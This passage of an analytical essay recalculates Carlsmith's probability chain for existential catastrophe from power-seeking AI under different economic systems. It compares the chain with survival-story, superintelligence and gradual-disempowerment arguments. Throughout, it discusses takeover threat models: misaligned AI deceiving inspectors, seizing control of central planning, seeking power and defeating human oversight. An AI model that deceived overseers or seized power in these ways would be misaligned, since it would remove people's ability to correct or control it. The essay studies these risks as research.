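States might still be rivals if every country adopted the same economic system. China and the Soviet Union both had planned economies when the Soviets withdrew their promised help with China's atomic bomb in 1959, and the two countries' troops fought on the border ten years later. The closest precedent for an international AI project is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first.

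#### How far these cases apply to AI

Nuclear and biological weapons programmes are good evidence that rivalry between states can produce dangerous technology by itself. They are much weaker evidence of how much danger markets add, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted to buy these weapons. Millions of people pay for AI, so competition for customers influences it in a way that it never influenced those weapons.

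The Soviet Union also did best in fields where the state was the main customer. It fell behind in computing, and from the late 1960s it based its main series of computers on IBM's designs. A planned economy might therefore develop APS systems later than a market economy, even if it handled them no more safely.

The historical cases help with premises 4 and 5, which depend on how people respond to danger. They help very little with the technical parts of premise 3, because anthrax spores and reactors do not try to deceive inspectors, as a misaligned AI might. People who cite these cases have also usually chosen them to make a point, so the cases cannot be used to estimate a probability. But they make it hard to defend greatly lowering the probability of premise 4 for a world in which private ownership has ended and hostile states remain.

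### Taking the deadline out of the calculation

Substitution means replacing the probabilities that another economic system would change, keeping the rest, and multiplying the chain again. The main pitfall is that Carlsmith's estimate only counts risk up to 2070, so a system that merely delays AI can look safer. In the earlier example of an economy that develops AI at half speed, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%, even though nobody there is more careful.

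The solution is to assume that APS systems become feasible in both economies, so premise 1 is certain. Carlsmith's other figures then give

80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 7.9%.

The baseline for the comparisons below is the risk given that people can build APS systems, which is why it is higher than 5.1%. The later premises have the same deadline, so a country that first became able to build such systems in 2069 would have almost no time for a disaster. To avoid counting that lack of time as safety, each economy should get the same number of years after the systems become feasible.

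Any benefit from using the extra time well belongs under premise 3. If the slower economy spent its extra years on alignment research and this reduced premise 3 from 40% to 30%, the total would fall from 7.9% to 5.9%, regardless of the deadline.

### Ending market rivalry but not state rivalry

In illustration A, every major country replaces its AI companies with a public laboratory, but the countries remain rivals. Carlsmith's figures stay the same except for premise 4, which falls from 65% to 60%. The 60%, like all the new figures in this section, is an illustrative guess. It assumes that public laboratories would be fewer and would give more attention to harm at home, but would no longer be disciplined by lawsuits and dissatisfied customers. The total becomes 7.3%, about a twelfth less than the baseline.

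Other guesses are reasonable too. Premise 6 stays at 95% in every row below.

| Assumption | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Illustration A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 7.3% |
| Public laboratories deploy much more carefully | 80% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 6.1% |
| They also do more alignment work | 80% | 35% | 50% | 40% | 5.3% |
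| They also want fewer agents and correct mistakes better | 72% | 35% | 50% | 35% | 4.2% |
| State rivalry becomes more hostile | 80% | 40% | 75% | 40% | 9.1% |
| It does, and an AI can seize central planning more easily | 80% | 40% | 75% | 45% | 10.3% |

Someone who expects markets to do a lot of harm can defend the 5.3% estimate. In Pinter's model, for example, competing firms spend too little on checking their AI agents, which would be a reason to lower the probability of premise 3. The 4.2% estimate assumes four separate improvements at once. Most people who think armies would take over the race can defend the 9.1% estimate. The range from 4.2% to 10.3% includes the baseline, so without a view on how states would behave, it is unclear whether ending private ownership would reduce the risk.

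For the next few years, the 60% figure may understate the role of markets, because the closest race is currently between American companies. But a strict safety law could also slow that race while leaving the companies privately owned. If such a law reduced premise 4 to 60%, the total would also be 7.3%.

### Ending all rivalry

Now suppose that one cautious international project develops all advanced AI, and that every state capable of competing with it has joined. This is illustration B, and its inputs are also guesses:

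- Premise 2 falls from 80% to 75%, because the project can afford specialised tools that cost more than agents.
- Premise 3 falls from 40% to 35%, because it can do more alignment research before building anything dangerous. The technical difficulties remain, so the reduction is small.
- Premise 4 falls from 65% to 30%, because the project has no competitor to beat and answers to everyone whom an accident might harm.
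- Premise 5 falls from 40% to 25%, because no rival would carry on after a warning and the project can recall its systems everywhere.

The total is then

75% × 35% × 30% × 25% × 95% ≈ 1.9%,

which is less than a quarter of the baseline. More than half of the reduction comes from premise 4 and about a third from premise 5, counting in halvings. Changing only those two premises would bring the total to 2.3%.

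With these inputs, ending market rivalry removes 0.6 percentage points of risk, and also ending state rivalry removes another 5.4. This split depends on guesses. If the more hopeful estimate of 4.2% for public laboratories is right, ending market rivalry removes 3.7 of the six points, but more than half of the remaining risk would still depend on rivalry between states.

The same proportional changes matter more to people who start out more worried. If premise 1 is treated as certain, Kokotajlo's figures give a risk of about 57%, which illustration B would reduce to 13%. The superforecasters' figures give about 0.26%, which it would reduce to 0.06%. Kokotajlo could reasonably accept large sacrifices for such a project, while the superforecasters could reasonably want other reasons for it.

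### What would halve the risk?

To halve the baseline, the product of the ratios has to be one half. There are several ways to get there:

- premise 4 alone falls from 65% to about 33%
- premise 3 alone, or premise 5 alone, falls from 40% to 20%
- premises 4 and 5 both fall by 29%, to about 46% and 28%
- premises 2 to 5 all fall by 16%, to about 67%, 34%, 55% and 34%

Reducing premise 4 to 33% would require developers to usually refuse to deploy systems that look useful but are secretly dangerous. That is hard to imagine while any developer, public or private, fears that another will go ahead. The combined cut to premises 4 and 5 is more plausible, and an agreement between states might achieve it without merging development into one project if they could verify that everyone complied.

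Halving the probability of premise 3 is mainly a technical task. A private company, a ministry or an international laboratory could discover a method, and the others could use it if the discoverer published it and it cost little. The economic system would influence how much money went into the search, but no change of ownership would guarantee success.

### One project with nobody to check it

Illustration B assumes that the international project is cautious. Ending rivalry removes one reason to be careless, but it does not make people careful, and a project with no competitors has no one outside it with the knowledge to point out its mistakes. Suppose its managers become so confident in their tests that premise 4 stays at 65%. The total rises from 1.9% to 4.1%. Now suppose that premise 5 is also 50% because every important system in the world runs on the same flawed model and there are no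 independent AI systems to help people regain control. The total becomes

75% × 35% × 65% × 50% × 95% ≈ 8.1%,

slightly more than the baseline. An overconfident monopoly could therefore be about as dangerous as the present race.

The project might also break up. If a member withdrew and the old rivalry resumed, the risk might return to about 7.3%, as in illustration A. Averaged over the two outcomes, the risk would still be less than half the baseline as long as the chance of a break-up stayed below about 38%. That leaves a lot of room for failure, but the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan never held its first meeting.

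Lovely supports exploring a CERN for AI, but he told Clearer Thinking that it might speed up progress by putting the best researchers in one place and giving them tens of billions of dollars. Faster progress would leave less time for alignment research, which might raise the probability of premise 3 instead of lowering it.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI might also make central planning workable, because it could handle the calculations that earlier planners could not. People would choose between its plans by direct democracy. A misaligned system would then already be advising on how to allocate everything, and could gain a great deal of influence by deciding which plans people saw. The polycentric governance they prefer, in which several independent bodies share authority, would provide some protection. Those bodies would need enough independence to stop a dangerous system, but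 they would also have to avoid racing each other to build one.

These totals exclude people using AI to take power for themselves, because Carlsmith's premises count only unintended power-seeking. A small group that controlled the world's only advanced AI could ask it to keep them in charge, and a perfectly aligned system would do so.

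## Applying the sort to other published arguments

All the recalculations so far use Carlsmith's six premises. He could have divided the same story into different steps, and other authors' arguments use quite different ones. If the economy's role changed completely with each list of steps, the results would reflect Carlsmith's choice of steps more than the danger itself.

### Carlsmith's three-premise version

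The shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix, which has no premise about incentives, runs as follows:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. It is much harder to build practically PS-aligned APS systems than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

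The probabilities of the three premises multiply to just over 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for the six premises. The table groups the six premises to match the three and compares the two versions using the discount formula.

| Part of the story | Three premises: probability | Share of the discount | Six premises: probability | Share of the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 14% | 65% | 15% |
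| Alignment difficulty (with incentives, in the longer version) | 35% | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| Everything after that | 20% | 52% | 25% | 47% |

How Carlsmith divides the argument barely changes the shares, but it greatly changes the sorting. The 20% premise combines the decision to deploy, the abilities of the AI, the human response and a value judgement, so it is technical, institutional and evaluative. The alignment premise is also mixed. Only feasibility, which accounts for 14% of the discount, is mainly of one kind. In the longer version, premises mainly of one kind account for 38%.

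The short version's three premises are enough to estimate the total risk, but not how much of it depends on the economy. From those premises alone, a reader could attribute anywhere from none to 86% of the discount to institutions.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics distrust long chains for a different reason. A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by listing many stages it must pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the "multiple stage fallacy". In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

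The even chances did not account for what each success would show about the candidate. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be better than even.

Forecasters' reluctance to give very high probabilities can distort the sorting as well as the total. Suppose a disaster requires a hard technical problem, with a probability of 50%, and five institutional failures, each with a true probability of 99%. The total should be about 48%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for anything uncertain would get about 30%. The institutional share of the discount would rise from 7% to 43%, although the forecaster had learned nothing about institutions. An author who splits one side of an argument into more steps can therefore make that side look like the main reason for optimism.

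Carlsmith's own figures don't suggest that using more premises lowers the estimate, since his shorter version gave a slightly lower total than the longer one. But he warned that he had become used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the comparison is a weak check.

He also defended long chains of premises. Using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. Some events do have many conditions, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better. He thought it might even be useful to expand his argument into many more premises.

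### Many routes to disaster

Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected that disaster can come by many routes. If so, the probability of a single chain of events understates the risk, however carefully someone estimates each step. Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, scientists might build a dangerous APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that did not meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. Still, he thought the six premises covered his main uncertainties, and he would worry much less about the next half-century if one of them proved false.

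Neither of these extra routes requires private owners to compete for profit. Including them would raise the total risk and reduce the market-specific share.

Other routes to catastrophe involve no loss of control. The forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a partly disjunctive model to estimate that an existential catastrophe would be about as likely if people kept control of AGI as if they lost it. Carlsmith's 5% excludes catastrophes in which people keep control, so it can't be used to judge how much those depend on the economy.

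### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four "survival stories", in each of which humanity survives because one of the premises is false.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Kind | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
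| Technical plateau | Nobody works out how to build extremely powerful AI | Mostly technical | Fast progress, with a lot of money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Institutional | Each party gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have no goal that destroying humanity would serve | Mostly technical | Competition with people for resources and control |
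| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Technical and institutional | Safety tools are fallible, and developers keep building stronger systems |

One working story is enough for survival, so Cappelen and his co-authors calculate the chance of disaster by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Carlsmith also multiplies conditional probabilities, but here each one is the chance that a protection fails.

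Their time frame is a few thousand years, so an economy that developed AI at half the speed would look hardly any safer. They also define survival more broadly than Carlsmith might. If AI systems governed the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, humanity would have survived by their definition. Carlsmith would probably count the same future as an existential catastrophe if people had lost power permanently and without choosing to. This disagreement is about values, so no fact about technology or the economy would settle it.

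#### Sorting the four stories

Technical plateau resembles Carlsmith's feasibility premise, and its boundary is similarly unclear. Cappelen and colleagues note that science needs investment, talent and suitable norms. If AI research stalled for lack of funds, that could count as either a technical or a cultural plateau.

Cultural plateau depends most on institutions. A ban would need wide agreement that AI is an existential threat, and governments and companies would have to give up large benefits. Even if they all accepted the danger, they would face the collective action problem that Anthropic described. The commercial benefits are partly specific to markets, but rivals would face the collective action problem under other economic systems too.

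A serious accident could make agreement more likely if AI were clearly to blame and no small adjustment would have prevented it. But the world tolerates a lot of harm from useful technology. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and cars kill more than a million.

In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne considered another possible trigger for a ban on AI development, unrest among workers who lose their jobs to AI. If this led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue and expect faster growth, which would tempt other countries to abandon the ban. An economy that protected its workers from unemployment would remove the cause of the unrest, and so remove one of the pressures for a ban.

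The alignment story is mostly technical, but one objection to it concerns markets. AI companies want to sell artificial workers to other companies, and a good worker helps its employer succeed. Since companies are often in conflict, their AI workers would be in conflict with some humans by design. Public ownership would remove this conflict, though a state could just as easily design AI systems to serve its own citizens against foreigners.

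In *Defending Alignment* (2025), Svarc replied that conflict need not lead to destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and plan for the long term, but this alone is no reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. He made a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always want more. An AI could likewise want some power without wanting enough to destroy anyone.

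Cappelen and his co-authors answered that states deter each other because they have comparable strength, which might not be true of humans and superintelligent AI. They added that AI systems might be more dangerous if people constantly replaced them, took the products of their labour and frustrated their goals. Whether people would treat AI this way depends on institutions, and a government ministry could do it as easily as a company.

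Oversight also has an institutional weakness that would remain after a change of ownership. As long as AI systems remain safe, researchers will be inclined to make them more powerful, until the safety tools no longer work. A public laboratory with no rivals could stop at some level of capability, but it would have to hold to that decision for thousands of years.

#### What the probabilities look like

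*AI Survival Stories* discusses several sets of probabilities, including those of a strong optimist who is highly confident in every story. Cappelen and colleagues consider that confidence unjustified, and it greatly affects the estimate. If each of the four stories had a 90% chance of working when the earlier ones had failed, the chance of disaster would be 0.01%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%.

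If each probability starts at 50% and a different economic system raised the chance of a lasting ban to 60%, the chance of disaster would fall by a fifth, to 5%. If all competing states joined one authority and the chance of a ban rose to 80%, the chance of disaster would fall to 2.5%. These figures are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the recalculations with Carlsmith's premises, because a ban depends more on agreement between rivals than on who owns the companies.

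The method's main weakness is the opposite of Carlsmith's. Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave out some ways to survive, while a list of steps towards disaster gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

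Adding a story called "anything else" would not help, since nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have not imagined. Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound and were happy to add this as a fifth story. They doubted that the overestimate was large, because they thought they had covered most of the main ways to survive.

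This fifth story complicates the case against competition. Many rival developers are more likely to produce many independent AI systems, while a single planned project might produce only one. But having many systems would help only if they restrained each other without a destructive war and the safe ones were strong enough, and an alignment tax would weaken the safe ones.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

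In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Their reasons are mostly technical. Like Carlsmith, they point out that training does not let developers choose a system's objectives directly. They argue that a superintelligence with alien goals would have uses for the resources that keep people alive, and that people could neither stop it nor learn from the failure and try again.

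"Anyone" includes a company, an army and an international laboratory. If the conditional claim is true, the cautious global project in illustration B would be safer only if it used its freedom from rivals to hold back, because better testing before deployment would not be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence, and their argument on that question is about institutions. They compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money than the last, but one of them will kill everyone, and nobody knows which. The money is a pressure specific to markets, but the fear that somebody else will climb higher applies to governments too. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international agreement to stop, which countries could sign without changing who owns their companies.

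Their argument is mostly about technology, but a reader who accepts it has to place nearly all remaining hope in institutions. If such a reader gives the conditional claim a probability of 95% and thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build superintelligence, the resulting risk is 76%. About four fifths of the remaining 24% comes from the possibility that people stop before building it.

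### Gradual disempowerment

Even successful alignment might not be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system seeks power and each does roughly what its users ask.

The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures depend on people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and their choices as customers. For example, soldiers may refuse orders if their government treats them badly enough.

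If AI replaces people in these roles, that influence shrinks. States that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, and states that rely on AI profits might do the same. Losses of influence in one area could then cause losses in another, for example when companies use their growing wealth to influence laws.

The main technical premise is that AI will become a better substitute for people across almost all mental work. The remaining steps depend largely on institutions:

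- Companies that insist on close human oversight lose customers to companies that let AI decide. This pressure is specific to markets.
- States hand over military and economic decisions to AI so that they do not fall behind other states. This is rivalry pressure.
- Officials want cheaper administration and tighter control, and individuals want AI companions who are endlessly patient. These motives need no competitor.

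A planned economy would remove the competition between companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy can move the problem to the state. If the government collected the income from AI and distributed it, people would depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on their taxes. They might be well off, but they would have little means of resisting if the government stopped serving them. The same danger would arise under public ownership unless people had some other power over the government.

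Vredenburgh, another commentator on the survival stories, raised the related problem of risks that build up slowly. No single step then looks dangerous enough to justify a ban, so a policy of avoiding seriously harmful choices might never apply. Cappelen and his co-authors replied that their long time frame can include slow disasters. Even so, detecting and disabling dangerous systems offers little protection when the systems are doing what people asked.

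Kulveit and his co-authors give no probability of their own. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result, in addition to other risks. This is a personal judgement that he did not break into premises.

If this route is realistic, the economic system could matter more than Carlsmith's premises suggest. In illustration A, ending private ownership while states remained rivals lowered his total by 0.6 percentage points. If gradual disempowerment added a separate risk of 10%, and the same change removed a fifth of it, the combined reduction would be 2.6 points. The 10% and the one-fifth are both guesses, and the reduction could disappear if the state became the institution that no longer needed people.

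### The arguments side by side

The table sorts the main steps of each argument by the kind of premise or pressure they involve. Steps that involve more than one kind appear in more than one column.

| Argument | Technical | Market-specific | Rivalry-based | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | Feasibility, most of incentives, much of alignment difficulty, part of disempowerment | Companies neglect safety or ignore harm to others | States and armies take risks to keep up | Disempowerment is a catastrophe |
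| Carlsmith, three premises | Feasibility, much of alignment difficulty, part of the final premise | Inside the alignment and final premises | Inside the alignment and final premises | Inside the final premise |
| Survival stories | No technical plateau, alignment fails, safety tools fail | Commercial benefits discourage a ban, and AI workers serve competing companies | Countries gain by breaking a ban | Which futures count as survival |
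| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training cannot set the right goals, and superintelligence defeats people | Each advance earns more money | Nobody stops while others continue | Very little, since everyone dies |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI can replace people in most mental work | Companies with less human oversight win | States give AI more authority to keep up | Losing influence is a catastrophe even for people who live well |

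Every argument depends on a technical claim about how capable AI will become, and a change of ownership would mainly affect when it becomes that capable. Every argument also depends on a reason why people would not stop in time. That reason always includes companies competing for profit, but also rivals that would still exist without private ownership.

The arguments differ most over alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any owner would almost certainly fail to align superintelligence. If they are right, economic reform would help mainly by making it easier to stop developing it. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system were aligned with its user, so that risk depends far more on economic and political institutions.
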